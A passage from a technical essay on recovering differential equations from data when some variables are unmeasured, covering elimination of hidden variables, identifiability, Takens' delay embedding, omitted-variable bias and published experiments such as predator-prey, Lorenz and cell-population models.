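One constant per star works because a star's mass stays the same. The number of lynxes changes from month to month. These are the predator-prey equations again, with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\delta = 0.075$:

$$\dot{x} = \alpha x - \beta xy, \qquad \dot{y} = \delta xy - \gamma y.$$

The hare count alone doesn't determine its rate of change, $\dot{x}$. On one of the cycles, the count is 20 twice, rising by 10 a month when there are 5 lynxes and falling by about 15.1 a month when there are 17.56.

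If a search may use only $x$, the best-fitting equation is $\dot{x} = 0$, in which the number of hares never changes. The population rises through 20 hares at a rate of 10 and falls through 20 at a rate of 15.1. Because the rise is slower, evenly spaced counts include more points from the rise than from the fall, in a ratio of 15.1 to 10. The average rate at 20 hares is then $(15.1 \times 10 - 10 \times 15.1)/25.1 = 0$, and the rates cancel in the same way at every other number of hares on the cycle.

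Algebra can do better. Let $u = \ln x$. Its rate of change is the growth rate per hare, which anyone can estimate from the hare counts:

$$\dot{u} = \frac{\dot{x}}{x} = \alpha - \beta y.$$

The lynxes are the only thing on the right that changes, so $\dot{u}$ tracks them. Differentiating again and using the lynxes' equation gives $\ddot{u} = -\beta y(\delta x - \gamma)$. Since $-\beta y$ equals $\dot{u} - \alpha$, this becomes

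$$\ddot{u} = (\dot{u} - \alpha)(\delta e^u - \gamma).$$

With 30 hares and 5 lynxes, for example, $\dot{u}$ is 0.5 and the equation gives $\ddot{u} = -0.5 \times 0.75 = -0.375$. The original equations give the same value, because the lynxes are increasing by 3.75 a month and each extra lynx lowers the hares' growth rate by 0.1.

A higher derivative has replaced the hidden variable. Describing the system's state still takes two numbers, but they are now the number of hares and how fast it is changing.

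Eliminating the lynx population from the equations also removes the predation rate $\beta$. Twice as many lynxes, each killing half as many hares, would leave exactly the same record of hares. Hong, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2018) analysed this case, with only the hares measured, in *Global Identifiability of Differential Models*. The constants $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are identifiable, but $\beta$ and the starting number of lynxes are not.

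A single count of the lynxes would determine $\beta$. If someone finds 5 lynxes when $\dot{u} = 0.5$, then $\beta = (1 - 0.5)/5 = 0.1$. Counting tracks or droppings would not be enough if nobody knows how many a lynx leaves. *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps* (2026) proves that with such an indirect measure the predation rate stays unidentifiable, even if ecologists also count the prey directly.

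### Testing what a record can determine

A hidden variable is observable if a perfect record of the measured variables, together with the equations, would determine its value. The related property for constants and formulas is called identifiability.

The usual test for observability, which *Observability and Controllability of Nonlinear Networks* (2013) traces to the 1970s, lists the measured variable and its successive derivatives as functions of the state. The hidden variables are locally observable if any small change in the state changes the list. If only the hares are measured, the list is $x$ and $\alpha x - \beta xy$. One more lynx changes the second entry by $-\beta x$, so if $\beta$ is known, the lynxes are observable when there are hares and unobservable when there are none.

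To test the constants, one can eliminate the hidden variables, as above, and see which constants the remaining equation determines. *Differential elimination for dynamical models via projections with applications to structural identifiability* (2021) describes a computer algorithm for the elimination, which quickly becomes too laborious by hand. A small example comes from Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*. It could describe a drug that moves between the blood, $X_1$, and the tissues, $X_2$:

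$$\dot{X}_1 = -k_1X_1 + k_2X_2, \qquad \dot{X}_2 = k_3X_1 - k_4X_2.$$

If only the blood is sampled, elimination leaves

$$\ddot{X}_1 + (k_1 + k_4)\dot{X}_1 + (k_1k_4 - k_2k_3)X_1 = 0.$$

The data determine two coefficients, but the model has four constants. If the coefficients are 5 and 4, then $k_1 = 3$, $k_4 = 2$, $k_2k_3 = 2$ and $k_1 = k_4 = 2.5$, $k_2k_3 = 2.25$ both fit perfectly. A sparse regression on blood data could recover the last equation exactly without determining how fast the drug leaves the tissues.

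This method assumes that the record determines every coefficient, which is not always true. Hong and colleagues give an example with two measured quantities, $y_1$ and $y_2 = \theta y_1 + \theta^2$, where $y_1$ never changes. If $y_1 = 1$ and $y_2 = 6$, then $\theta$ could be 2 or −3. DAISY, a program that relies on this assumption, reported that $\theta$ was unique. Hong and colleagues wrote their own program, SIAN, which doesn't need the assumption.

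Hong's result for the hares also takes the form of the equations as known, and symbolic regression doesn't. This costs more than it may seem to. Let $Z = y^2$, and describe the hidden population by $Z$ instead of the number of lynxes. The equations become

$$\dot{x} = x - 0.1x\sqrt{Z}, \qquad \dot{Z} = 0.15xZ - 3Z.$$

They produce the same hare record as the original pair, but the death rate of the hidden population is 3 a month instead of 1.5. Loman and colleagues prove more generally that if the two interaction terms may be any functions, the hare record determines the hidden population only up to a scale and a power, and its death rate is not identifiable. If the two terms must be proportional, so that each hare killed adds a fixed amount to the lynx population, only the scale is undetermined. The pair with the square root does not meet this condition, because $x\sqrt{Z}$ and $xZ$ are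 not proportional.

A search would pick the original pair because it is shorter, and here that happens to be right. But a preference for short equations can't determine the hidden variable's scale. *A joint optimization approach to identifying sparse dynamics* (2025) notes that when the third variable of a Lorenz-type system is hidden, rescaling it gives infinitely many systems with the same number of terms and the same measured behaviour. Extra knowledge can fix the scale. In *Learning Governing Equations of Unobserved States in Dynamical Systems*, Grigorian, George and Arridge (2024) searched for a hidden species' equation when the equations of the two measured species, including their constants, were already known, and those equations fix the scale.

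It also matters which variable is missing. Loman and colleagues consider two substances, where $X_2$ controls the production of $X_1$ through an unknown function $f$:

$$\dot{X}_1 = f(X_2) - cX_1, \qquad \dot{X}_2 = X_1 - dX_2.$$

Measuring only $X_1$ identifies $f$, even though $X_2$ is the input to $f$, provided that $f$ is not a straight line and is at least locally invertible. Measuring only $X_2$ determines only $c + d$ and $f(X_2) - cd\,X_2$, so a change in the decay constants $c$ and $d$ that keeps their sum fixed can be offset by adding a straight line to $f$. In fits to simulated data for $X_2$, a wide range of functions matched equally well. Knowing the starting amounts of both substances would remove the ambiguity.

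Researchers can run these checks before collecting any data, but work on symbolic regression often overlooks them, Yuan and Benyahia (2026) find in *Comprehensive Framework for Model Discovery and Discrimination*. They build the checks into a search for the equations of a chemical reaction in which some substances are not measured.

### Why the remaining equation is usually harder to find

Written in terms of the hares themselves, the equation without lynxes is

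$$\ddot{x} = \frac{\dot{x}^2}{x} + 0.075x\dot{x} - 1.5\dot{x} - 0.075x^2 + 1.5x.$$

Each of the original equations had two terms, both simple products. This one has five, including a fraction that a library of polynomials doesn't contain. Taking logarithms removes the fraction, but then the library needs $e^u$ and $\dot{u}e^u$, which an ecologist who didn't know about the lynxes would have little reason to include.

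Lorenz's model of convection is a harder case. Its variable $x$ is the speed of the circulating fluid, $y$ is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and $z$ measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line:

$$\dot{x} = 10(y - x), \qquad \dot{y} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \dot{z} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

Suppose only $x$ is measured. The first equation gives $y = x + \dot{x}/10$, and substituting this into the second gives

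$$z = 27 - \frac{11\dot{x} + \ddot{x}}{10x}.$$

Putting both into the third equation leaves an equation for $x$ alone, which Shaa and Guet (2026), in *Differential-Embedding Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems from Scalar Time Series*, set out to recover from data:

$$\dddot{x} = \frac{\dot{x}\ddot{x} + 11\dot{x}^2}{x} - \frac{41}{3}\ddot{x} - \frac{88}{3}\dot{x} + 720x - x^2\dot{x} - 10x^3.$$

The equation for the Lorenz system in $x$ and its derivatives alone has seven terms, as many as the original system, but two are fractions, one has degree three in $x$ and another multiplies $x^2$ by a derivative. For the Rössler system, another chaotic model with seven terms, measuring $x$ leads to a fraction with twelve terms in the numerator and two in the denominator. Measuring $y$ instead gives an equation without a denominator, so the choice of measured variable can determine whether a standard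 library of candidate terms is adequate.

The division by $x$ arises because, in Lorenz's model, $z$ affects the other two variables only through the product $xz$. When $x$ is zero, the value of $z$ makes no difference to them at that moment. About 5% of the time, $x$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, where small errors in the derivatives become large errors in $z$.

Noise also causes larger errors in each higher derivative. If measurements are accurate to 0.01 and taken every 0.1 time units, they give the first derivative to within about 0.07, the second to within about 2.4 and the third to within about 16. Each additional hidden variable typically requires one more derivative. Shaa and Guet recovered the equation above almost exactly from noise-free simulations, but could not recover its coefficients at 15% noise.

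There is another way to eliminate the lynxes, which avoids derivatives. Their equation gives their growth rate as $\delta x - \gamma$, so their number at time $t$ depends on all the hares they have had to eat since the start:

$$\dot{x} = \alpha x - \beta\, y(0)\, x \exp\left(\int_0^t (\delta x(s) - \gamma)\,ds\right).$$

The integral is a memory term because the rate now depends on the whole past of $x$. The constant $\beta$ appears only in the product $\beta\,y(0)$, so the same ambiguity remains.

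Physicists often handle unmeasured variables by writing an equation for the measured part of a system alone. *Positive-Real Identification of Sparse Mori-Hamiltonians from Partial Observations* (2026) derives such an equation directly from how the measured signal correlates with its own past. Recovering the hidden part requires stronger conditions and is possible only for hidden motions that affect the signal enough to be detectable.

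*Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) describes a program that can fit an equation to the measured variables alone and label it an "effective law". The paper calls such an equation always identifiable given enough data, though possibly more complex than the true one. This is right in the sense that the data determine which equation fits best, but for the hares, without a memory term or a second derivative, that equation is $\dot{x} = 0$. Bakarji, Champion and colleagues (2022) are more accurate in *Discovering Governing Equations from Partial Measurements with Deep Delay Autoencoders*, where they say that a closed equation in the measured variables generally doesn't exist.

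### Takens' theorem

Past readings can replace derivatives. When there are 20 hares, there were about 19.0 a tenth of a month earlier if the number is rising, and about 21.6 if it is falling. The two counts together distinguish 5 lynxes from 17.56, which the current count alone can't do. Replacing unmeasured variables with past values of a measured one is called delay embedding.

Norman Packard and colleagues showed in 1980 that a single measured variable could reconstruct a system's behaviour, and Floris Takens proved a general theorem in 1981, which Robinson (2005) states in full. Suppose that the states of a system form a smooth, bounded surface of dimension $m$. Measure one smooth quantity $h$ at equal intervals $\tau$, and collect $2m + 1$ readings in a list:

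$$\big(h(t),\; h(t - \tau),\; \dots,\; h(t - 2m\tau)\big).$$

For generic systems and measurements, this list is an embedding of the surface, which means that different states always give different lists and that one can translate smoothly between states and lists in both directions. Since the state determines what happens next, the list does too, so some rule must give the next reading from the previous ones. Takens also proved a version that uses derivatives instead of past readings, which is closer to eliminating the lynxes.

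The number $2m + 1$ comes from geometry. A closed loop has dimension $m = 1$. Drawn on paper, it may cross itself like a figure of eight, and a slight nudge to the line only moves the crossing, whereas in three dimensions it separates the strands. Three readings are therefore enough when hare and lynx populations follow a single closed cycle.

The states a chaotic system visits can form a set with a fractional dimension instead of a smooth surface. Casdagli, Sauer and Yorke (1991) extended the theorem to such sets and proved that it is enough to have more readings than twice the dimension. The set for Lorenz's model has a dimension of about 2.06, so five readings are enough.

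Fewer readings may be enough in practice. Shaa and Guet counted false neighbours, which are points that look close together only because too few readings are used, and with three readings these made up less than 1%. Three coordinates are too few for exact results, at least when they are derivatives. *A sliding mode observer perspective on chaos synchronisation of turbulent flows* (2026) cites an analysis showing that $x$, $\dot{x}$ and $\ddot{x}$ do not embed Lorenz's model, and that adding $\dddot{x}$ is enough.

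The theorem leaves a good deal open:

- **Noise and spacing.** The original version assumes a noise-free signal and a system without random effects, as *Numerical Model Construction with Closed Observables* (2015) points out. According to *Stabilizing Embedology* (2016), it also doesn't address how the number of readings or the time between them affects the quality of the reconstruction.
- **Exceptions.** "Generic" means that the good measurements are open and dense among all possible ones, as *Measure-Theoretic Time-Delay Embedding* (2024) explains. Any bad measurement then has a good one arbitrarily close to it, but a particular sensor may still be one of the bad ones. A record of rainfall can't reveal the number of hares, however long it is, because hares don't affect the rain.
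- **Coordinates.** The reconstruction matches the true system only up to an unknown smooth change of coordinates, a point made in *Kolmogorov-Sinai entropies identify optimal observables for prediction and dynamics reconstruction* (2026). The number of lynxes, its square and its logarithm are all equally good by this standard.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee a readable formula. For a sine wave with angular frequency $\omega$, the rule is simple, since the next reading is $2\cos(\omega\tau)$ times the current one minus the previous one. For the hares, the predator-prey equations are short but the rule isn't, because it has to express the result of running them for a time $\tau$, and in general they have no solution in standard functions. Bakarji and colleagues add that the theorem gives no method for finding the map back to the original variables, which may be arbitrarily complex. Their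 method trains a neural network to look for coordinates in which a short equation exists.

### Measuring x is not the same as measuring z

Lorenz's model has a symmetry that produces one of the exceptions. If you change the signs of $x$ and $y$ and leave $z$ alone, both sides of the first two equations change sign, and the third equation stays the same because $(-x)(-y) = xy$. Two systems that start at $(1, 2, 20)$ and $(-1, -2, 20)$ will therefore have the same $z$ forever, even though the fluid circulates in opposite directions. You can't tell which system you are observing from a record of $z$, however long or precise it is.

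The theorem is still correct. If the sensor recorded $z + 0.001x$, the two systems would give different readings, which in theory should be enough to tell them apart. But the readings would differ by at most about 0.04, while $z$ itself ranges over more than 40, so even slight noise would hide the difference.

A record of $x$ does distinguish the two systems, because $x$ in one is the negative of $x$ in the other. The formulas above then give $y$ and $z$ from $x$ and its derivatives, except when $x$ is zero.

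Some standard measures of observability do not detect this symmetry. Shaa and Guet computed an index of how strongly small changes in the state affect the measured variable and its first two derivatives. Its median value was about five times as high for $z$ as for $x$, which would suggest that $z$ is the better choice. The index compares each state only with its close neighbours, so it misses the symmetry between distant states such as $(1, 2, 20)$ and $(-1, -2, 20)$. *Testing Dynamical System Variables for Reconstruction* (2018) found that another index also misses the symmetry. It used a statistic that does detect it, by checking whether nearby points in the reconstruction correspond to nearby points in the full system.

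Even a good record of $x$ gives a reconstruction whose symmetry differs from the original's. The set of states in $(x, y, z)$ looks the same after half a turn around the $z$ axis. In $(x, \dot{x}, \ddot{x})$, changing the sign of $x$ changes all three signs, so the reconstructed set is symmetric through the origin instead, as *Global Topology from an Embedding* (2007) describes. According to *Assessing observability of chaotic systems using Delay Differential Analysis* (2020), recovering the rotational symmetry requires measuring at least two of the variables. The symmetry of an equation found for $x$ alone therefore comes from measuring only $x$, not from the fluid.

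### Unmeasured causes in unordered data

All of these reconstructions depend on the order of the readings. In a table of separate cases, such as one planet from each of many stars, there are no past values to stand in for what is missing. With enough data, a search that minimises squared error approaches the average outcome at each value of the measured variable:

$$\hat{T}(a) = \text{average of } \frac{a^{3/2}}{\sqrt{M}} \text{ over the stars whose planets are at distance } a.$$

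In the evenly mixed table this average had the right form, because the masses were unrelated to the distances. Suppose instead that a survey finds distant planets mainly around heavy stars, so that $M = a$ in its table. Then $T = a^{3/2}/a^{1/2} = a$. This formula fits every planet perfectly and has only one node, so a search should choose it under any rule for balancing error against size. But it gives the wrong effect of distance, because it predicts that a planet four times as far from the same star takes four times as long to orbit, when it actually takes eight times as long.

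More generally, if mass grows as $a^k$ in the table, the search will find $T = a^{(3-k)/2}$:

| Mass in the table | Formula found | Predicted effect of four times the distance | True effect around one star |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M = 1$ | $T = a^{3/2}$ | 8 times as long | 8 times as long |
| $M = a$ | $T = a$ | 4 times as long | 8 times as long |
| $M = a^3$ | $T = 1$ | no change | 8 times as long |

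In the last row, distance seems to have no effect. Statisticians call this problem omitted-variable bias. Real masses would scatter around the trend, but a 20% scatter in mass would scatter the periods by only about 10%, which looks like ordinary measurement error. Held-out data from the same survey would not expose the mistake, because new planets would fit the formula as well as the old ones did. Several planets orbiting the same star would expose it, because the star's mass is the same for all of them and their periods follow the $3/2$ power of distance.

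When a cause is unmeasured, a search can also include an irrelevant column in the formula. Among ordinary stars, heavier ones are hotter. If the table listed temperatures but no masses, a search would probably include temperature as a stand-in for mass and gain a lot of accuracy, although a star's temperature has no effect on its planets' orbits. The formula would fail for a white dwarf, the hot remnant of a dead star, which can be much hotter than the sun but have little more than half its mass.

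The formula can be wrong even if the hidden cause is unrelated to everything in the table. Suppose each patient clears a drug exponentially, so that a fraction $e^{-kt}$ remains after $t$ hours, and the clearance rate $k$ differs between patients. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1 per hour, the average fraction remaining is

$$\text{average of } e^{-kt} = \frac{1}{1 + t}.$$

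A search on one blood sample from each of many patients, taken at different times, would find this short formula and treat the remaining variation as noise, but no patient's drug level follows the formula. After four hours it gives 20%, while a patient with the average clearance rate has less than 2% left. The unmeasured star masses did less damage in the evenly mixed table only because mass multiplies the period by the same factor at every distance, whereas the effect of $k$ grows with time. Several samples from each patient would show the exponential curves, and a search could then fit one clearance rate per patient, as it did with one constant per star.

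## Experiments in which a variable is deliberately withheld

Even when a perfect record provably determines an equation, a search may not find it. To test whether a method can, researchers simulate a system with known equations, delete one or more variables from the output, run the method on the rest, and compare the result with what they deleted. The experiments differ mainly in how much the researchers supply beforehand, from the exact equations of every measured variable to little more than the number of hidden variables.

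### Supplying the equations of the measured variables

Grigorian and colleagues supplied the most. One of their systems is a food chain of three species, with every constant equal to 1:

$$\dot{x} = x - xy, \qquad \dot{y} = -y + xy - yz, \qquad \dot{z} = -z + yz.$$

The researchers removed the middle species $y$ from the data and its equation from the model, leaving the other two equations unchanged. They replaced the missing equation with a neural network that takes $x$, $y$ and $z$ and outputs a rate for $y$. To train the network, they simulated all three species and adjusted its weights to fit only $x$ and $z$ to the data, which consisted of 40 readings of each over less than half a cycle. They trained ten networks this way, averaged their outputs and ran PySR on the average.

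PySR returned $\dot{y} = \theta y + xy - yz$, with $\theta = -1.0004$ for noiseless data, $-1.005$ at 2% noise and $-0.995$ at 5%. At 10% noise the method generally failed. These equations came from averaging the networks before the search. When the researchers instead ran PySR on each network separately at 5% noise and then averaged the equations, they got nine terms, including $-1.40y$ in place of $-y$. Over ten times the training period, the equation found by averaging first stayed close to the true curves, while the network it came from went badly wrong.

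Their harder test was a five-variable version of Lorenz's convection model, with two variables and their equations missing. From 25 readings of each of the other three variables, the method recovered both missing equations, with constants within 0.15% of their true values, but the researchers tested it only on data with no noise or 0.3% noise.

The supplied equations make these problems easier than they look. Rearranging the first equation of the food chain gives $y = 1 - \dot{x}/x$, so the record of $x$ determines the hidden species at every moment, in the right units. In the five-variable model, similar algebra gives both missing variables. The method suits a researcher who knows exactly how the measured species respond to the missing one and lacks only the missing one's equation, which is probably uncommon.

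### Supplying the kind of hidden variable

A biologist may know what is hidden without knowing any of the equations in full. Tumours and bacterial colonies contain dividing cells and dormant ones, and a stain for dividing cells leaves the dormant ones uncounted. Nguyen and Flores (2026), in *Observable-Reduction-Guided Sparse Regression for Partially Observed Active-Quiescent Systems*, described such a population with

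$$\dot{v} = f(v) - \gamma_2 v + \gamma_1 w, \qquad \dot{w} = \gamma_2 v - \gamma_1 w,$$

where $v$ is the number of active cells, $w$ the number of dormant ones, $f$ the growth law, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ the rates at which cells wake up and go dormant. They treated the growth law as unknown. Eliminating $w$ gives

$$\ddot{v} = \big(f'(v) - \gamma_1 - \gamma_2\big)\dot{v} + \gamma_1 f(v).$$

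The growth law appears twice here, once as $f(v)$ and once as its slope multiplied by $\dot{v}$. The library therefore paired each candidate for the growth law with that candidate's slope multiplied by $\dot{v}$, giving 26 terms. The candidates were four powers of $v$ and nine functions that level off, of the form $v^n/(K^n + v^n)$.

They compared this library with two polynomial ones. One looks for $\dot{v}$ in terms of $v$, as an ordinary SINDy user might, and the other looks for $\ddot{v}$ in terms of $v$ and $\dot{v}$:

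| True growth law | Polynomials for $\dot{v}$ | Polynomials for $\ddot{v}$ | 26 paired terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8v^2$ | Wrong equation | Exact | Exact |
| $0.08v^2 - 0.01v^3$ | Wrong equation | Exact | Exact |
| $1.5v^2/(1 + v^2)$ | Failed on later growth | Failed on later growth | Exact |

In the first two rows, using the second derivative was enough because the true terms are polynomials. The special library made a difference only in the third row, where Nguyen and Flores trained on early growth, when $v$ is small, and tested on the later stages, when growth levels off. The polynomial library for $\ddot{v}$ returned 13 terms, including $0.6v^2 - 0.592v^4$ where the true equation has $0.6v^2/(1 + v^2)$. These are almost equal for small $v$, since $v^2 - v^4$ is the start of the series expansion of $v^2/(1 + v^2)$. At $v = 2$, however, the two polynomial terms give $-7.1$ and the true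 term gives $0.48$.

The 26-term library returned

$$\ddot{v} = 1.5\,\frac{2v}{(1+v^2)^2}\,\dot{v} - 0.65\,\dot{v} + 0.6\,\frac{v^2}{1+v^2},$$

which gives the hidden rates as well. Dividing 0.6 by 1.5 gives $\gamma_1 = 0.4$, and subtracting that from 0.65 gives $\gamma_2 = 0.25$, both correct. The test was somewhat favourable, because the library's values for $K$ were 0.5, 1 and 2 and the true value was 1. A population with $K = 1.3$ would fall between the library's entries.

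The pairing also makes it possible to check the fitted equation without knowing the true one. For the second growth law, the fitted terms $0.16v\dot{v}$ and $0.032v^2$ imply $\gamma_1 = 2 \times 0.032/0.16 = 0.4$, and the terms $-0.03v^2\dot{v}$ and $-0.004v^3$ imply $\gamma_1 = 3 \times 0.004/0.03 = 0.4$. If the two estimates had disagreed, the equation could not have come from a population of this kind, however well it fitted.

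Many experiments measure only the total number of cells, $u = v + w$, which is harder to work with. The total grows at the rate $\dot{u} = f(v)$, so the program has to work backwards from the growth rate to the number of active cells. For $f = 0.8v^2$ this gives

$$\ddot{u} = 1.789\,\dot{u}^{3/2} + 0.716\,u\,\dot{u}^{1/2} - 1.3\,\dot{u}.$$

Nguyen and Flores recovered this equation with a library of fractional powers, which there would be little reason to include without first doing the elimination. A polynomial fit for $\dot{u}$ gave constants as large as 6.6 million.

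When growth levels off, the unknown constants end up inside the fractional powers, and the program has to search for them from a starting guess. Nguyen and Flores tried three guesses. The first led to impossible values. The second gave a residual of only 0.05%, but its constants were off by about 14%. The third led to the exact answer, but four of its five constants were already correct and the fifth was 3% off.

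A further problem with the growth law $0.08v^2 - 0.01v^3$ is that the growth rate alone doesn't determine the number of active cells. Growth slows when there are too many of them, so a total that grows by 0.64 per unit of time could mean 4 active cells or 6.47.

Nguyen and Flores used noiseless data and exact derivatives throughout. They describe this as a best case, meant to separate difficulties caused by the missing variable from those caused by noise. The failures are stronger evidence than the successes, because second derivatives estimated from real data are much less accurate.

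### Supplying the number of variables

Lu, Ariño and Soljačić (2021), in *Discovering Sparse Interpretable Dynamics from Partial Observations*, trained two components together without supplying any complete equation. A neural network takes the record of the measured variables and outputs a value for the hidden variable at each moment. A sparse model, built from a list of candidate terms, then gives the rate of change of every variable, including the hidden one. The program uses this model to calculate the first, second and higher derivatives of the measured variables, and compares them with derivatives estimated from the data.

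The higher derivatives are needed to test the hidden variable's equation. Suppose the hares are measured, the lynxes are hidden, and the network estimates 5 lynxes at a moment when there are 30 hares. With the predator-prey constants used earlier, the hares then increase by 15 a month, whatever equation the lynxes follow. But the hares' second derivative, $\ddot{x}$, does depend on the lynxes' equation. If the lynxes are increasing by 3.75 a month, as the true equation gives, $\ddot{x}$ is $-3.75$. If the sparse model wrongly held the lynxes constant, $\ddot{x}$ would be $7.5$, and training to reduce the mismatch would move the model towards a better equation.

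For the chaotic Rössler and Lorenz systems, Lu and colleagues measured two of the three variables and recovered the correct equations. The reconstructed hidden variable was off by 0.046% of its range for Rössler and 0.17% for Lorenz. These errors apply only to the shape of the hidden variable's curve, because the measured variables can't determine its units. Two systems spread over a surface gave similar results, with errors of 0.014% for a substance diffusing from a hidden source and 0.1% for predators and prey.

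The method did less well on light travelling through an optical fibre. Detectors measure the strength of a light wave but not its phase, the position of the wave within its cycle. Lu and colleagues gave the method more information here, including the general form of the wave equation and two symmetries. It found the right equation but reconstructed the phase with a relative error of 0.35. Part of that error came from a slow drift that built up over time. The change in phase from one point of the fibre to the next, which the drift affects less, had an error of 0.057.

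Lu and colleagues set the number of variables in advance, so their tests don't show whether the method could detect that a variable was missing. They also acknowledge that higher derivatives make the method sensitive to noise.

*EKF-SINDy* (2024) simulated a building with two coupled oscillating parts, measured only one, and tested a model with no variable for the other. The researchers could not get an accurate SINDy model from the measured part's data unless they added its past readings.

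### Fitting thousands of models by simulation

Stepaniants, Hastewell and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering dynamics and parameters of nonlinear oscillatory and chaotic systems*, avoided derivatives altogether. They also fixed the number of variables by hand, at two for systems that repeat and three for chaotic ones. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Write an equation for each variable that contains every polynomial term up to a chosen degree.
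2. Choose random constants, simulate the equations, and adjust the constants until the measured variable matches the data. Repeat this from about 20,000 random starts.
3. Discard the models that fit badly, settle down or blow up when run for longer.
4. Group the remaining models by the similarity of their constants and take the largest group.
5. Rank the terms by how consistent their constants are within that group, and refit models with only the top five terms, the top six, and so on. The user then chooses among them.

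Their main simulated test was the FitzHugh–Nagumo model of a nerve cell,

$$\dot{v} = v - \tfrac{1}{3}v^3 - w + I, \qquad \dot{w} = \tau(v + a - bw),$$

where $v$ is the voltage, $w$ a slower recovery variable that stayed hidden, and $I$, $\tau$, $a$ and $b$ are constants. From three oscillations of $v$ with 50% noise, about 4,000 of the 20,000 models passed the filters, and 427 formed the largest group. The top seven terms were exactly the seven true ones. This is far more noise than the derivative-based methods tolerate, probably because a simulated curve has to fit the whole record at once.

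The user's choice in the last step still matters. At 30% noise, a five-term model also reproduced the oscillations, but it describes a different oscillator, in which $w$ has no effect on its own rate of change. The largest drop in error came at seven terms, which favoured the true model, but a user who wanted the shortest acceptable equation could have chosen the five-term model.

They also applied the method to laboratory recordings in which only one quantity was measured. For the voltage in a squid's giant nerve fibre, they chose a two-variable model with nine terms. The same terms also described recordings from other squid, with similar constants after refitting. For the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, in which a chemical solution keeps changing colour, they measured only the colour and found a seven-term model that also fitted three further experiments. The reaction involves more than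 20 substances, so the model's single hidden variable can't fully describe the chemistry. It presumably represents the combined effect of many of them, and no measurement of it exists to compare with the model.

### One variable of the Lorenz system

Lorenz's model allows a direct comparison between hiding one variable and hiding two. When Stepaniants and colleagues withheld $z$ and gave their program three time units of $x$ and $y$, it returned the seven true terms, with only the scale of $z$ undetermined. From new starting points, the recovered equations predicted $x$ and $y$ for an average of 6 time units, or about eight loops, before drifting noticeably from the true values.

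From $x$ alone, it returned another model with seven terms:

$$\dot{x} = p_1x + p_2y, \qquad \dot{y} = p_3x + p_4xz, \qquad \dot{z} = p_5 + p_6z + p_7xy.$$

This model lacks the $-y$ term in Lorenz's second equation and has an extra constant in the third. It still predicted $x$ for 3.63 time units on average, and its chaotic trajectory looked almost identical to the true one.

Stepaniants and colleagues then proved that no choice of constants can make it exactly right. Eliminating the hidden variables gives an equation for $x$ with the same terms as the true one. But if the coefficient of $x^2\dot{x}$ is correct, the coefficients of $\dot{x}^2/x$ and $x^3$ must have the same size, and in the true equation their sizes are 11 and 10. A program can still fit a short record very closely by using a value in between.

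Bakarji and colleagues also worked from $x$ alone. Their program takes 128 successive readings of $x$, spanning about a tenth of a time unit, and compresses them to ten numbers. One neural network turns these into three new variables, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, and a second turns them back into the readings. At the same time, sparse regression looks for short equations that the three variables obey. The program also requires $z_1$ to equal the measured $x$ and a simulation of the equations to reproduce the readings. Takens' theorem ensures that suitable variables exist, but the training has to find them.

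For Lorenz's model, this procedure returned

$$\dot{z}_1 = -16z_1 + 2.5z_2z_3, \qquad \dot{z}_2 = 8z_2 - 16z_1z_3, \qquad \dot{z}_3 = 8z_2^2 - 1.4z_3^2.$$

These equations have six terms, four of them nonlinear, while Lorenz's have seven, two of them nonlinear. Their trajectory has the same two-lobed shape, and Bakarji and colleagues describe it as almost a rescaled and shifted copy of the original.

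The six-term equations are not an exact copy of Lorenz's model in other coordinates. When $x$ and $y$ are zero in Lorenz's model, $z$ decays exponentially. When $z_1$ and $z_2$ are zero in the six-term equations, $z_3$ eventually falls as $1/(1.4t)$, which is much slower. No smooth, reversible change of coordinates can turn one kind of decay into the other. The six-term equations are therefore a good imitation of the system, and their shortness is not evidence that they are closer to the truth.

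The result also depended on where the training started. The network found suitable coordinates when the true equations were held fixed. Training that started from the true constants with large random changes consistently gave a two-lobed chaotic system, but training from entirely random constants did so only with some settings. This is a serious limitation because a scientist studying an unknown system has only random constants to start from.

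Bakarji and colleagues also tried the method on a video of a chaotic waterwheel, a mechanical counterpart of Lorenz's model. Software tracked the spokes and calculated the wheel's speed, the only measured variable. The resulting equations reproduced the rough shape of the motion but had 32 terms, up to degree three. The researchers attribute this to the short, noisy video, which had only 24 frames a second, and expect that more data would give a shorter model.

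### Snapshots of a population

Sometimes every relevant quantity is measured, but no individual is measured twice. Measuring a single cell's gene activity usually destroys the cell, so a biologist measures one group of cells on the first day and a different group on the second. The biologist then cannot tell which later cell corresponds to which earlier one. If the values are 1 and 2 for two cells on the first day, and 2 and 3 for two others on the second, activity may have risen by 1 in every cell, or by 2 in some cells and not at all in the rest.

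Dakhmouche, Lunati and Gorji (2025), in *Robust Symbolic Regression for Dynamical System Identification*, search for equations that carry one snapshot into the next. They score each candidate by the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that would turn the predicted population into the observed one. This doesn't require matching individual cells. They derive a guarantee on the number of snapshots needed for a given accuracy, and report results competitive with the best existing methods on networks of coupled oscillators and on gene-activity data from single cells.

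A guarantee of this kind needs assumptions, because snapshots alone generally do not determine the dynamics, as *Simulation-Free Learning of Population Dynamics with Wasserstein Lagrangian Residuals* (2026) points out. If a population is spread evenly around a circle and everyone moves around it at the same speed, every snapshot looks the same, whatever the speed. The timing of the snapshots can also hide the motion. If a weight on a spring takes one second per cycle and is observed every half second, it alternates between two positions, and those positions do not determine its speed at those moments.

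### Whether an equivalent equation counts as success

The table collects what the simulated tests withheld, what the researchers supplied, and what they got back:

| Study | Hidden | Supplied or assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grigorian and colleagues | One of three species | Exact equations of the other two | Correct equation at up to 5% noise |
| Grigorian and colleagues | Two of five Lorenz variables | Exact equations of the other three | Correct equations at up to 0.3% noise |
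| Nguyen and Flores | Dormant cells | Two kinds of cell, a list of growth laws | Exact equation, without noise |
| Nguyen and Flores | Which cells are active | Also the form of the growth law | Exact in one case, dependent on the starting guess in another |
| Lu and colleagues | One of three variables | Number of variables, list of terms | Correct equations, hidden curve within 0.2% |
| Lu and colleagues | Phase of a light wave | Also the form and symmetries of the equation | Correct equation, poor phase |
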